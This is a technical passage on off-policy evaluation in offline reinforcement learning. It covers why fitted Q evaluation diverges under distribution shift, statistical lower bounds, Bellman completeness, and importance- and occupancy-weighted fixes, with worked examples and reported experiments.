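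| After the regression | 1.08 | 2.16 | 2.16 | 1.71 |

The Bellman update lowers the largest error but raises the average error on the data, because it copies B's error to A, where half the records come from. The regression lowers the average error but raises the largest. Both errors are 8% higher at the end of the round than at the start.

If the records matched the target policy's shares, 0.1 for A and 0.9 for B, the root-mean-square error would fall at both steps, from 1.92 to 1.80 and then to 1.78. Under these weights, most of the error that the update copies from next states was already counted in the average, because the states the policy visits lead to other states it visits. For this reason, occupancy-weighted FQE gives records more weight where the target policy goes more often.

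### How errors compound with many features

In *Instabilities of Offline RL with Pre-Trained Neural Representation*, Wang, Salakhutdinov and colleagues (2021) derived the same recursion for a linear predictor with any number of features. They studied FQE, which they call fitted Q-iteration, because many practical algorithms follow its pattern, including the deep Q-network when it trains on stored data and updates its targets slowly.

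Let the prediction be $\phi(s,a)^\top\theta$, where $\phi$ is a vector of features, and let $\theta^*$ be the parameters that give the true values. After each round,

$$\theta_t - \theta^* = \gamma L\,(\theta_{t-1} - \theta^*) + \varepsilon, \qquad L = \hat\Lambda^{-1}\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\phi(s_i,a_i)\,\phi(s'_i,\pi(s'_i))^\top.$$

The matrix $\hat\Lambda$ is the average of $\phi\phi^\top$ over the $N$ records, plus a small penalty that keeps the parameters from becoming too large. The term $\varepsilon$ contains the noise in the records and the bias from that penalty. After $T$ rounds the error is

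$$\theta_T - \theta^* = \sum_{t=1}^{T}(\gamma L)^{t-1}\varepsilon + (\gamma L)^T(\theta_0 - \theta^*).$$

In the two-state example, $L$ is the single number $(4-2p)/(4-3p)$. With more features, the error grows exponentially if repeated multiplication by $\gamma L$ keeps stretching it in some direction.

More data of the same kind reduces the noise but barely changes this growth rate, because $L$ approaches a value that depends on the mixture of states. Four times as much data halves the noise, but if errors grow by 8% per round, nine more rounds about double them and undo the improvement.

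Wang and colleagues also simulated a case without noise. They drew 100 random features for each state and its successor and chose rewards that a linear predictor could fit exactly. With 100 or 200 records and $\gamma = 0.99$, the error grew exponentially over 100 rounds, though more slowly with 200 records. The features covered every direction and the data had no noise, so neither missing information nor noisy outcomes caused the growth.

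They proved that errors stay under control if the features of the next state and the target policy's action are not much larger than those in the data. For every direction $x$ in feature space, the requirement is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(x^\top\phi(s',\pi(s')))^2\big] \le C\;\mathbb{E}\big[(x^\top\phi(s,a))^2\big] \quad\text{with } C < 1/\gamma^2,$$

and the data must also cover the features of the starting states. In the two-state example this guarantees convergence for $p$ below about 0.25, while FQE actually converges up to 1/3. The condition is therefore somewhat stricter than necessary, but not by much. At $\gamma = 0.99$, $C$ must be below about 1.02.

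### An experiment with pre-trained features

These examples use artificial features, and features learned for the task itself might work better. Wang and colleagues tested this on six simulated control tasks from OpenAI Gym: MountainCar, CartPole, Ant, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d. In each task, they trained an agent by letting it interact with the simulator. They then used its final policy as the target policy and the last hidden layer of its value network as the features. A linear predictor with these features should represent the target policy's values well, at least in states the agent often visited.

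One experiment started with one million samples from the target policy and added up to two million from a policy that acted at random. The target policy's samples stayed in the dataset, so each addition only increased the available information. Because these samples made up at least a third of every dataset, the density ratio was at most about 3.

The extra data generally made FQE less accurate. Wang and colleagues plotted those results as error curves, but they gave exact numbers for least-squares temporal difference learning (LSTD), which solves directly for the parameters that another FQE round would leave unchanged. The table gives LSTD's root-mean-square errors over 100 states, averaged over five repetitions, with the states' mean true value for scale.

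| Task | Mean true value | Target-policy data only | Plus 0.5 million random samples | Plus 1 million | Plus 2 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 412 | 44.0 | 48.1 | 57.9 | 72.8 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,054 | 24.9 | 27.5 | 30.1 | 36.7 |
| Hopper | 321 | 2.2 | 9.4 | 13.2 | 16.9 |
| Walker2d | 337 | 13.9 | 32.7 | 45.6 | 67.8 |

The error rose almost eightfold in Hopper and fivefold in Walker2d, where it reached 20% of the mean value. The increase in HalfCheetah is less certain, because the last figure has a standard deviation of 21.3.

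LSTD has no rounds in which errors could compound, but its solution becomes very sensitive to noise near the threshold between convergence and divergence. In the two-state example with $\gamma = 0.9$, LSTD divides the noise by a quantity proportional to $1 - 3p$, which approaches zero as $p$ approaches $1/3$.

FQE's errors were far larger when Wang and colleagues added one million samples from a weaker policy instead of random samples. They tried four weaker policies in each task, for 24 cases in total. FQE's error exceeded 1,000 in 9 cases, including all four in Ant, where predicting zero everywhere would have given an error of about 420. In 19 cases the error was larger than the average gap in value between the target policy and the weaker one, so FQE's estimates could not reliably show which was better. Four of the other five cases were in HalfCheetah, where the gaps were large.

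The results were also erratic. In Walker2d, the errors for the four policies, from strongest to weakest, were 121, more than 1,000, 43 and more than 1,000.

The features may have fitted the true values poorly in states that only the added policies visited. This could explain some of the smaller increases in error, since a shared predictor has to trade off accuracy between states. It doesn't explain errors above 1,000 well, because a regression on the true values is unlikely to do so much worse than predicting zero. In several cases the error also grew exponentially from round to round, as the recursion predicts.

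The target policy stayed fixed, so a shift towards actions with overestimated values cannot have enlarged the errors, as it may have in the Hopper experiments by Fujimoto and colleagues. Wang and colleagues also chose the best of five penalty strengths by comparing the results with the true values, which an analyst with only offline data could not do. However, they kept the features frozen, so the results do not show how a network that keeps learning its features would perform.

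Later tests had more mixed results. Van der Laan and Kallus ran ordinary FQE on a version of a classic seven-state counterexample and on randomly generated decision problems with few transitions per state. It converged slowly or diverged when the data differed enough from what the target policy visits or when the discount factor was high. In their pole-balancing task, with $\gamma = 0.98$ and 50 datasets of 25,000 transitions each, FQE's error in the policy's value averaged 6.0. Occupancy weighting reduced this error by only 14%, which suggests the mismatch between norms was a minor source of error in that task.

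### Good feature coverage is not enough for any algorithm

Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020) proved in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?* that no algorithm, even one better than FQE, can avoid this growth in the worst case. They assumed that a linear predictor with $d$ features can represent the values of every policy, and that the data cover all directions in feature space as evenly as possible. Even then, an algorithm may need on the order of $(d/2)^H$ records to estimate a policy's value to within a constant error, where $H$ is the number of steps in an episode.

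The proof uses a task with $H$ levels. Each level has $m = d/2$ ordinary states and one special state. In an ordinary state, the first action leads to the special state on the next level, and the second action leads to the corresponding ordinary state. Special states always lead to the next special state. Every episode starts in the special state on the first level, but the data contain only ordinary states.

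Each combination of an ordinary state and an action has its own feature, so the predictor can value each one separately. A special state has a feature of $1/\sqrt{m}$ for each of the $m$ combinations that use the first action. Its predicted value is therefore $\sqrt{m}$ times the average predicted value of those combinations.

The ordinary states on the last level give rewards of +1 or −1, with an average of $r_0$. All other rewards in the data are zero. Wang, Foster and Kakade chose the unseen rewards in the special states so that the linear rule holds exactly. This choice multiplies the value by $\sqrt{m}$ at each level back toward the start, so the starting state has a value of $r_0\,m^{H/2}$.

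The policy is worth 0 if $r_0$ is 0, and 1 if $r_0$ is $m^{-H/2}$. In the data, the two cases differ only in the average reward on the last level, and detecting that tiny difference takes on the order of $m^H$ records. With 20 features and 10 steps, an analyst would have to distinguish a 50% chance of +1 from a 50.0005% chance, which takes on the order of 10 billion records.

This difficulty makes errors grow in FQE. FQE's prediction for the last special state contains a small error due to noise. All the ordinary states one level earlier can lead to that special state, so the predictions for taking the first action in them contain the same error. The special state on their level multiplies this shared error by $\sqrt{m}$, and the process repeats on every level. The estimate is still right on average, but its variance grows exponentially with $H$.

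In a one-step task the targets are observed rewards, so errors in one prediction don't carry over to another. With $d$ features and $n$ records, least squares recovers the parameters with a total squared error of about $d/n$. The feature vectors have a length of at most 1, so the prediction error in any state, even one missing from the data, can't exceed the error in the parameters. With 20 features and 20,000 records, the squared error is on the order of 0.001. Good features and even coverage are therefore enough for ordinary regression, but with the same features and coverage, the values in a long task can be infeasible to learn accurately.

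Wang, Foster and Kakade also proved an upper limit on the squared error of a version of FQE that works backwards one level at a time. The limit includes the product $C_1 C_2 \cdots C_H$, where each $C_h$ measures the mismatch in features at level $h$. If each factor is 2, the product over 20 levels is about one million.

### Bounded density ratios are not enough either

The data in that construction never include the special states, so the largest density ratio is infinite. This left open whether data on every reachable state would solve the problem. Chen and Jiang conjectured in 2019 that it would not, even if the function class contained the true values. Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues proved the conjecture in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021), using a task in which no density ratio exceeds 16 and only two value functions are possible.

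The task has very many intermediate states, some of which form a hidden group. The target policy moves from the start to a random member of this group. From there it goes either to X, where the reward is 1 at every step, or to Y, where the reward is always 0. Intermediate states outside the group lead to Z or Y, but no policy can reach them from the start. The data contain all the intermediate states equally often and no records of the reward in Z. The task has two versions.

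| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of intermediate states in the hidden group | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Probability of X from a state in the group | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Probability of Z from a state outside the group | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Reward per step in Z | 1/3 | 1 |
| Average reward per step after leaving any intermediate state | 1/4 | 1/2 |

The target policy is worth twice as much in version 2. But in both versions, the recorded transitions from intermediate states go to X one eighth of the time, Z three eighths and Y half. An analyst can tell the versions apart only by seeing the same intermediate states more than once, which is rare when there are many states.

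Foster and colleagues proved that the number of records needed for reliable answers grows at least in proportion to the cube root of the number of states. With $10^{15}$ states, for instance, at least about 5,000 records are needed. That is not a huge number, but the minimum grows without limit as the number of states increases, and tasks with camera images have far more than $10^{15}$ states.

Even with unlimited data, FQE keeps whichever of the two functions it starts with. Without discounting, the function from version 1 gives an average target of 1/8 × 1 + 3/8 × 1/3 = 1/4 at the intermediate states, which equals its own prediction there. The function from version 2 gives 1/8 × 1 + 3/8 × 1 = 1/2, which also equals its own prediction.

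The construction relies on unreachable states, which data from real policies would not contain, so Foster and colleagues proved a second theorem for data that a mixture of policies could have produced. The number of records must then grow with the number of states or exponentially with either the density-ratio limit $C$ or the horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$. This result is weaker when density ratios are moderate, because its coverage term is $2^{C/32}$, which is only 4 when $C$ is 64 but about one million when $C$ is 640.

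Both theorems assume that the data consist of separate transitions, and Foster and colleagues asked whether complete episodes would help. *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Role of State Aggregation and Trajectory Data* (2024) showed that they do not help policy evaluation when the only assumption about the function class is that it contains the target policy's values. The paper attributes the difficulty to the density ratio in a simplified task, which merges states that the function class cannot tell apart. In the example, all the intermediate states merge into one, which leads to Z three eighths of the time. The data contain no records from Z, so the ratio in the merged task is infinite.

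### Which assumptions restore the guarantees?

Realizability and good coverage must be combined with at least one further assumption. One such assumption is small distribution shift, as in the condition $C < 1/\gamma^2$. Foster and colleagues point out that realizability and bounded density ratios suffice if every action has only one possible result. They also cite a guarantee that requires a stricter form of coverage, in which the data contain the possible successors of every state, including states that no policy can reach. Their own example does not meet this requirement because Z is missing from the data. Other methods assume that a second function class contains the correct density ratios.

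Complete episodes can help under a stronger assumption about values. *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Learning in Offline RL* (Tkachuk and Weisz, 2024) shows that if the values of every policy are linear in the features and density ratios are bounded, the number of episodes needed to find a nearly optimal policy grows only polynomially with the number of features, the horizon and the density-ratio limit. The method treats the task as a simpler one that skips certain states. Unlike separate transitions, a complete episode records the rewards collected during each skip. *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Policy Evaluation in Fixed-Horizon Offline RL* (2025) extends the result to policy evaluation.

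The most common assumption is Bellman completeness, which means that the function class contains the exact bootstrapped target of each of its members. With enough data, each regression then reproduces its target without distortion, leaving only the Bellman update, which shrinks the largest error in every round. Wang and colleagues showed that under this assumption FQE needs only a polynomial number of records, even when the distribution shift is not small, as long as the data cover all directions in feature space.

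Engineers cannot simply obtain completeness by choosing a larger function class. Three classes for the two-state example illustrate the difficulty:

- A class that contains only the zero function is complete, because the bootstrapped targets of zero are zero.
- The class of all predictions of the form $(w, 2w)$ is larger but incomplete. At $\gamma = 0.9$ the bootstrapped targets of $(1, 2)$ are $(1.8, 1.8)$, which it does not contain.
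- The class of all possible pairs of values is complete again.

All three classes contain the true values. In ordinary regression, enlarging the class never worsens the best available fit, although it may increase the effect of noise. In FQE, each added function has its own bootstrapped targets, which the class must also contain to be complete. A larger neural network may therefore be closer to the true values but further from completeness.

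Completeness can also require a very large class. In the task by Foster and colleagues, when bootstrapped targets are computed in version 2 from the value function of version 1, they differ between states inside and outside the hidden group. A complete class must therefore contain a separate function for every possible group, and the number of these groups is exponential in the number of states. The number of records needed for the usual guarantees depends on the logarithm of the size of the class, so it would again grow with the number of states.

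Practical predictors probably fall somewhere between completeness and these worst cases. Zanette (2023), in *When is Realizability Sufficient for Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, measures how far a class is from completeness with a number $\beta$ between 0 and 1. It is the largest fraction of any member's Bellman error that the class cannot represent:

$$\beta = \sup_{f\in\mathcal{F}}\,\inf_{g\in\mathcal{F}}\,\frac{\lVert g - \mathcal{T}f\rVert}{\lVert f - \mathcal{T}f\rVert},$$

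where $\mathcal{T}f$ is the exact bootstrapped target of $f$ and the norm weights states and actions by their frequency in the data. If the class contains the true values and $\beta$ is below 1, the error in the policy's value is at most on the order of

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\cdot\frac{1}{1-\beta}\sqrt{\frac{C\ln(|\mathcal{F}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. Here $C$ measures how much larger the squared Bellman error can be under the target policy than on the data, and $|\mathcal{F}|$ is the number of functions in the class. Earlier analyses predicted an error that would remain however much data one collected. In Zanette's bound, incompleteness only slows learning. A $\beta$ of 0.7 raises the limit on the error by a factor of about 3.3, which about 11 times as many records would offset.

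The bound applies to the predictor that FQE converges to, if it converges. In the two-state example with $p = 1/3$, $\beta$ is 1 and a round of FQE leaves every value of $w$ unchanged, so the data do not determine which value is correct. With $p = 1$, $\beta$ is 0 and only the correct value, $w = 0$, is left unchanged. FQE never reaches it from any other starting point, because each round makes the error 1.8 times larger.

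## Does weighting the training data towards the target policy help?

A predictor with shared parameters is fitted mainly to the states that are common in its training data, and fitted Q evaluation (FQE) can diverge when those data differ from what the target policy visits. Importance weighting addresses both problems by multiplying each record's error by its density ratio, which is how often the target policy visits that state and action divided by how often they appear in the data. This reduces the error on states the target policy visits when the predictor has to trade off accuracy between states, but it makes the fit noisier and cannot replace missing data.

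### Importance-weighted regression

As in the density-ratio bound, multiplying each state's error by $w(s) = d^\pi(s)/d^b(s)$ turns an average over the training distribution into an average over the target policy's visits, provided the training distribution includes every state that the policy visits. Importance-weighted regression applies this to squared errors by choosing

$$\hat f = \arg\min_{f} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(s_i)\,\big(f(s_i)-y_i\big)^2.$$

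The weights change how much each state counts, but not the targets $y_i$. If the targets are returns collected under the behaviour policy, the weighted fit still estimates that policy's values.

In the earlier example, the predictor must use one constant $c$ for both the common state A, with value 0, and the rare state B, with value 1. The weights are about 0.505 for A and 50 for B, so the weighted loss is $0.5c^2 + 0.5(1-c)^2$, and the best constant moves from 0.01 to 0.5. This lowers the target error from 0.49 to 0.25, but anyone who compared the two fits by ordinary held-out error would choose the unweighted one, which is worse for the target policy.

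The price is noise. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted records whose average would have the same variance:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

For 100 records that include B once, this is 100²/2,525, or about 4. Half of the fitted constant depends on a single record.

If the returns have variance $\sigma^2$ in both states, noise adds $\sigma^2/n_{\text{eff}}$ to the target error. The total is about $0.25 + \sigma^2/4$ with weights and $0.49 + \sigma^2/100$ without them. These are equal when the standard deviation of the returns is about 1, which is also the gap between the true values of A and B. When the returns are less noisy, weighting helps even though B has only one record. With 10,000 records the effective sample size is about 400, so noise adds much less error to the weighted fit, while the unweighted fit still has an error of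 0.49.

The effective sample size can be misleading when a state is missing from the sample. The probability that 100 draws all miss B is 0.37. When this happens, all the weights are equal, so the formula gives the maximum of 100, but the fitted constant is 0, as it would be without weights.

### When weights make no difference

If the predictor stores a separate number for each state, the weighted loss splits into one sum per state. The best prediction for state B is then the average of B's targets, whatever positive weight multiplies them.

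Weights change the best fit only when the function class cannot represent the true values. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, give the example of a straight line fitted to a curve. The line cannot match the whole curve, and the weights influence which parts it fits well. If the class contains the true function, unweighted regression also finds it with enough data, and weighting may only add noise.

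Weighting can also correct for differences that are irrelevant to the prediction. Suppose a new policy treats patients later in the day, and the time of day has no effect on survival. Density ratios that include the time of day will reduce the effective sample size without removing any bias. *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (2026) explains that weighting for an irrelevant shift increases the error, although ignoring a relevant one causes bias. It also cites conditions under which unweighted kernel regression already learns at the best possible rate.

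### Do neural networks respond to weights?

A large neural network can often fit every training record, so it may behave like the predictor with a separate number for each state. Byrd and Lipton tested this by training networks to tell images of cats from images of dogs, using 5,000 of each and class weights ranging from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights changed how many test images the networks labelled as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, that number no longer clearly depended on the weights.

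Networks trained with different weights agreed on 82% of test labels on average, compared with 78% for networks that differed only in their random starting point. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the first compares majority votes over nine runs, which removes some of the randomness. Still, a very large change in the weights had little lasting effect. Byrd and Lipton found the same pattern in a language model trained to recognise paraphrases.

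The likely explanation is that a network trained with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, can keep reducing its loss after it classifies every training example correctly, by making its outputs larger. The examples closest to the boundary between the classes then dominate the loss, and in linear networks the final boundary depends on where those examples lie and not on their weights. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) develops a formal theory of the effect. *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (2026) cites a result that weighted and unweighted training reach the same solution if they run long enough, but cautions that researchers can describe it explicitly only in limited settings.

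Stopping training early, penalising large parameters and using batch normalisation, which rescales the network's internal signals, all preserve some of the effect of the importance weights. But *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) points out that the strength of the effect then depends on settings unrelated to the weights. An engineer who has computed the right density ratio still does not know which penalty would give it the right influence.

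These experiments changed the frequency of classes, whereas a new policy changes the frequency of states, which are the predictor's inputs. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), a small project, tested a change in the frequency of inputs using images, but its results were inconclusive.

Value predictors usually minimise squared error, and a similar result holds there in a simple case. Suppose a linear predictor has more parameters than records, the records' feature vectors are linearly independent, and gradient descent starts from zero. Whatever the weights, every step adds a linear combination of those feature vectors to the parameters. Only one such combination fits all the targets exactly, so all positive weights lead to the same predictor.

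Weights may have more effect in FQE. Engineers often take only a few gradient steps before recomputing the bootstrapped targets, so each regression stops early. Weights had the most effect early in training in Byrd and Lipton's experiments, although results for predicting image labels may not carry over to predicting values.

### From action ratios to visitation ratios

Importance weighting over many steps requires knowing how often each policy reaches each state. If the data include the behaviour policy's action probabilities, an analyst can weight a whole episode by the product of its action ratios, $\prod_t \pi(a_t|s_t)/b(a_t|s_t)$. But the variance of this product can grow exponentially with the length of the episode.

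*Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the problem with states arranged in a circle. The behaviour policy usually moves clockwise and the target policy usually moves anticlockwise. If each policy takes its preferred direction 80% of the time, the action ratio is 0.25 for a clockwise move and 4 for an anticlockwise move. The ratio's average under the behaviour policy is 1, but its average square is 0.8 × 0.0625 + 0.2 × 16 = 3.25. Over a ten-step episode, the average square of the product of the ratios is 3.25 to the tenth power, or about 131,000. A million recorded episodes would therefore have an effective sample size of only about 8.

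Yet in the long run the two policies visit any given state equally often, so the visitation ratio is 1 everywhere and each record's weight is just the ratio for its own action. The effective sample size is about 31% of the records, regardless of episode length.

In most tasks the visitation ratio is unknown, and the analyst has no data from the target policy to estimate it directly. Liu and colleagues use the fact that visits must balance. Every visit to a state either starts an episode or follows from a visit to an earlier state. For any test function $f$, the correct ratio $w$ therefore satisfies

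$$\mathbb{E}_b[w(s)f(s)] = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}[f(s_0)] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_b\!\left[w(s)\frac{\pi(a|s)}{b(a|s)}f(s')\right].$$

Checking the balance separately in every state is impractical when most states appear only once. Liu and colleagues instead measure the imbalance with a class of test functions and choose the ratio that makes the largest imbalance as small as possible. If that class contains the target policy's true value function, the largest imbalance bounds the error in the policy's estimated value.

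They tested the method on a taxi simulation with 2,000 states, a pendulum and a traffic simulator. In the taxi task, it was almost as accurate as running the target policy. Its error fell as episodes became longer, whereas methods based on products of ratios got worse. The taxi's behaviour policies were mixtures of the target policy, trained for 1,000 rounds, and an earlier version of it, trained for 950, so the tests do not show how accurate the method is when the behaviour policy is very different from the target policy.

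### Occupancy-weighted FQE

Liu and colleagues estimated only a policy's overall value and suggested weighted value functions as future work. Van der Laan and Kallus use visitation ratios to weight the regressions in FQE. They first define a distribution that starts from a state in the data, takes an action from the target policy, and then follows that policy:

$$d_\beta = (1-\beta)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\beta^t\,\xi P_\pi^t.$$

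Here $\xi$ is the distribution of the starting state and action, $P_\pi$ moves one step forward under the target policy, and $\beta$ is a discount factor that may differ from $\gamma$. The weight $w_\beta(s,a)$ is $d_\beta$ divided by the data distribution. Occupancy-weighted FQE then works as follows:

1. Estimate the weights $\hat w_\beta(s_i,a_i)$ once.
2. Compute the same bootstrapped targets $y_i$ as in ordinary FQE.
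3. Fit the next predictor by weighted least squares:

$$Q_{k+1} = \arg\min_{f\in\mathcal F}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \hat w_\beta(s_i,a_i)\big(y_i-f(s_i,a_i)\big)^2.$$

4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the same weights.

The proof that errors shrink is short. Let $h$ be the difference between two predictors. The difference between their exact bootstrapped targets is $\gamma P_\pi h$. The square of an average is at most the average of the squares, so

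$$\mathbb{E}_{d_\beta}\big[(P_\pi h)^2\big] \le \mathbb{E}_{d_\beta P_\pi}\big[h^2\big].$$

The definition of $d_\beta$ implies $d_\beta = (1-\beta)\xi + \beta\,d_\beta P_\pi$. Both terms are non-negative, so $d_\beta P_\pi$ is nowhere more than $1/\beta$ times $d_\beta$, and

$$\gamma\,\lVert P_\pi h\rVert_{d_\beta} \le \frac{\gamma}{\sqrt\beta}\,\lVert h\rVert_{d_\beta}.$$

The weighted regression uses the same norm, so it cannot increase the distance if the function class is closed and convex. Each round therefore multiplies the distance by at most $\gamma/\sqrt\beta$, which is below 1 if $\beta$ exceeds $\gamma^2$. Setting $\beta = \gamma$ gives a factor of $\sqrt\gamma$. A larger $\beta$ makes errors shrink faster but can make the weights more variable.

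The diverging two-state example, in which the predictor must value B at twice A, shows the effect. With $\gamma = \beta = 0.9$, the results are:

| Share of records from A | Error factor per round without weights | With weights | Effective share of records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 92% |
| 0.5 | 1.08 | 0.91 | 55% |
| 0.9 | 1.52 | 0.92 | 12% |
| 1 | 1.8 | No valid weights | – |

Weighting stops the divergence whenever the data include B, but the fit becomes noisier as B gets rarer. When every record comes from A, there are no B records to weight more heavily.

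Occupancy weighting can also give the correct overall value when the predictor is wrong about individual states. Suppose $\beta = \gamma$, $d_\beta$ starts from the task's real starting states, and the predictor is a single constant. With exact weights, FQE converges to the target policy's average reward divided by $1-\gamma$, which is the policy's expected return. Van der Laan and Kallus prove that the overall value is also correct for any suitable class of predictors that allows a constant to be added freely to the predictions. Fitting this constant makes the average Bellman error under the target policy zero, so the error in the policy's value is also zero.

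### Estimating the occupancy weights

Van der Laan and Kallus (2026), in *Fitted Occupancy-Ratio Evaluation without Bellman Completeness*, estimate the weights with a procedure they call FORE, which resembles FQE but uses no rewards. It starts with a weight of 1 for every record. Each round moves the currently weighted data one step forward under the target policy, mixes in some starting states, and fits a new density ratio to the result.

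In the version that supplies weights to FQE, let $x_i$ be a recorded state and action, $x_i^0$ the same state with an action from the target policy, and $x_i^+$ the next state with such an action. Each round fits a function $g$, the logarithm of the ratio up to a constant, by minimising

$$\log\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i e^{g(x_i)}\Big) - (1-\beta)\frac{1}{n}\sum_i g(x_i^0) - \beta\,\frac{\sum_i \hat w(x_i)\,g(x_i^+)}{\sum_i \hat w(x_i)}.$$

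The new weight is $e^{g(x)}$, rescaled to average 1 over the data. In the two-state example with half the records from A, the first round gives the correct weights of 0.1 and 1.9, because every transition leads to B.

FORE avoids FQE's instability because one of its steps shrinks the Kullback–Leibler divergence between distributions and the other, the fitting step, minimises the same divergence. Moving two distributions through the same transitions cannot increase their divergence, and mixing the same starting states into both reduces it to at most $\beta$ times its previous size. With enough data, FORE therefore converges to the correct ratio if its function class contains that ratio, the class is convex and bounded, and the data cover the target policy's visits. It does not need completeness or a second class of test functions.

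The analysis also assumes that the ratio is positive throughout the data. Van der Laan and Kallus warn that the ratio may be harder to estimate than the value function when overlap is weak, there are many continuous variables, or the policy is nearly deterministic.

### The error bound and the known lower bounds

For occupancy-weighted FQE with estimated weights, van der Laan and Kallus prove a bound on the root-mean-square error under $d_\beta$. With $\bar\gamma = \gamma/\sqrt\beta$, and leaving out constants, it has the form

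$$\Big(\frac{1+\bar\gamma}{2}\Big)^{K} e_0 + \frac{\varepsilon_{\text{app}}}{1-\bar\gamma} + \frac{\varepsilon_{\text{sample}} + \varepsilon_{\text{weights}}}{1-\bar\gamma}.$$

The first term comes from stopping after $K$ rounds, where $e_0$ is the initial distance from the predictor that exact weighted FQE would reach. The second depends on $\varepsilon_{\text{app}}$, the error of the best function in the class. The sampling error grows with the square root of the largest density ratio, so weighting still needs good coverage. The guarantee multiplies the approximation error by about 19 when $\gamma = \beta = 0.9$ and by about 200 when both are 0.99, so it can be loose in long tasks.

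Errors in the weights matter only where the function class cannot represent the bootstrapped targets. If the class is Bellman complete, every positive weighting has the same exact solution and $\varepsilon_{\text{weights}}$ is zero. If the class contains the true values but is not Bellman complete, it can still fit the bootstrapped targets exactly at the solution, so errors in the weights have less effect near it. Ordinary FQE uses a weight of 1 everywhere, and more data does not reduce the resulting error in the weights.

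Stability is guaranteed if every weight is within a fraction $\varepsilon$ of its true value, with $\varepsilon$ below $(1-\gamma)/(1+\gamma)$ when $\beta = \gamma$. This allows errors of about 5% at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 0.5% at $\gamma = 0.99$. FQE can remain stable with much larger errors. In the two-state example with equal numbers of records from A and B, it converges as long as A's weight is less than half of B's. The correct ratio is 1 to 19, so the ratio could be 9 times too high and FQE would still converge.

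Foster and colleagues proved that realizability and bounded density ratios are insufficient. The guarantee is consistent with this proof because it also assumes that a manageable class contains the correct weights. In the task used in the proof, the target policy visits only a hidden group of intermediate states. If $d_\beta$ starts where the task starts, exact weights remove all the intermediate states outside the group. The average target inside the group is then 1/4 in version 1 and 1/2 in version 2, which identifies the correct value function. But a class that contains these weights for every possible group must be enormous, so the number of records needed to estimate them grows with the number of states.

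Weighting does not help in the linear construction by Wang, Foster and Kakade either. The data there never include the special states that the target policy visits, so the weights do not exist.

### How much does occupancy weighting help in tests?

Van der Laan and Kallus first tested exact weights on the seven-state counterexample and the randomly generated decision problems where ordinary FQE had been slow or unstable. Weighted FQE remained stable in both.

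They then tested weights from FORE. In a seven-state task, one state makes up about 5% of the data but 79% of the target policy's discounted visits. Each exact round of ordinary FQE multiplied the error by 2.103, and weighting reduced this factor to 0.801. In a second task, with continuous states and actions, weighting reduced the factor from 1.22 to 0.68. With 10,000 transitions in that task, the root-mean-square error in the policy's value over 300 repetitions was about 41,800 for ordinary FQE and 0.052 for weighted FQE.

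These tasks were designed to make ordinary FQE fail, and the function classes contained both the true values and the true ratios. Occupancy weighting fixed FQE in the continuous task, but a competing method that searches for the largest Bellman error over a class of test functions was more accurate, with an error of 0.025.

Weighting helped less in the pole-balancing test, which is based on the CartPole task. It reduced mean error by 14%, from 6.000 to 5.148, and gave a better estimate in 44 of the 50 datasets. The 95% confidence interval for the average reduction was 0.611 to 1.087, so the improvement is modest but unlikely to be due to chance.

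One reason may be that the policies were similar. Both used the same formula to decide which way to push the cart, and the target policy was only somewhat more random. The median effective sample size was 75.9% of the records, so the weights did not differ much. The remaining error may come from noise or from the limited set of features that both methods used.

When the data omit some of the target policy's visits, van der Laan and Kallus suggest estimating only the reward collected before the policy first reaches an uncovered state and action. Their modified version of FORE learns where coverage ends and estimates $m$, the share of discounted visits that occur before that point. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, and $\hat J$ is the average discounted reward collected before that point, the policy's full average lies between $\hat J$ and $\hat J + 1 - m$. For example, if $\hat J$ is 0.5 and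 $m$ is 0.9, the full average is between 0.5 and 0.6, apart from estimation error. In simulations with missing coverage and 10,000 transitions, the median error in $\hat J$ was 0.0067. Clipping the ordinary FORE weights afterwards gave a median error of 0.124, though ordinary FORE is not designed to estimate this quantity.

### Tempered weights and unbounded ratios

Full weighting may be too noisy even when the data include every relevant state. Van der Laan and Kallus suggest tempering the weights, which means raising them to a power $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 and rescaling them. Applied to the single constant for states A and B, with 100 records that include B once, tempering gives:

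| $\alpha$ | Fitted constant without noise | Effective sample size | Target error without noise | Target error when returns have a standard deviation of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 100 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.09 | 60 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| 0.8 | 0.29 | 12 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Full weighting is best without noise, but when returns are noisy, an exponent of 0.8 does better than either full weighting or none. The best exponent depends on the noise and on how wrong the unweighted fit is at B, and an analyst with one record from B can't estimate either well. In FQE, tempering also moves the regression away from the norm in which errors are guaranteed to shrink, so an exponent that is too small could make FQE diverge again.

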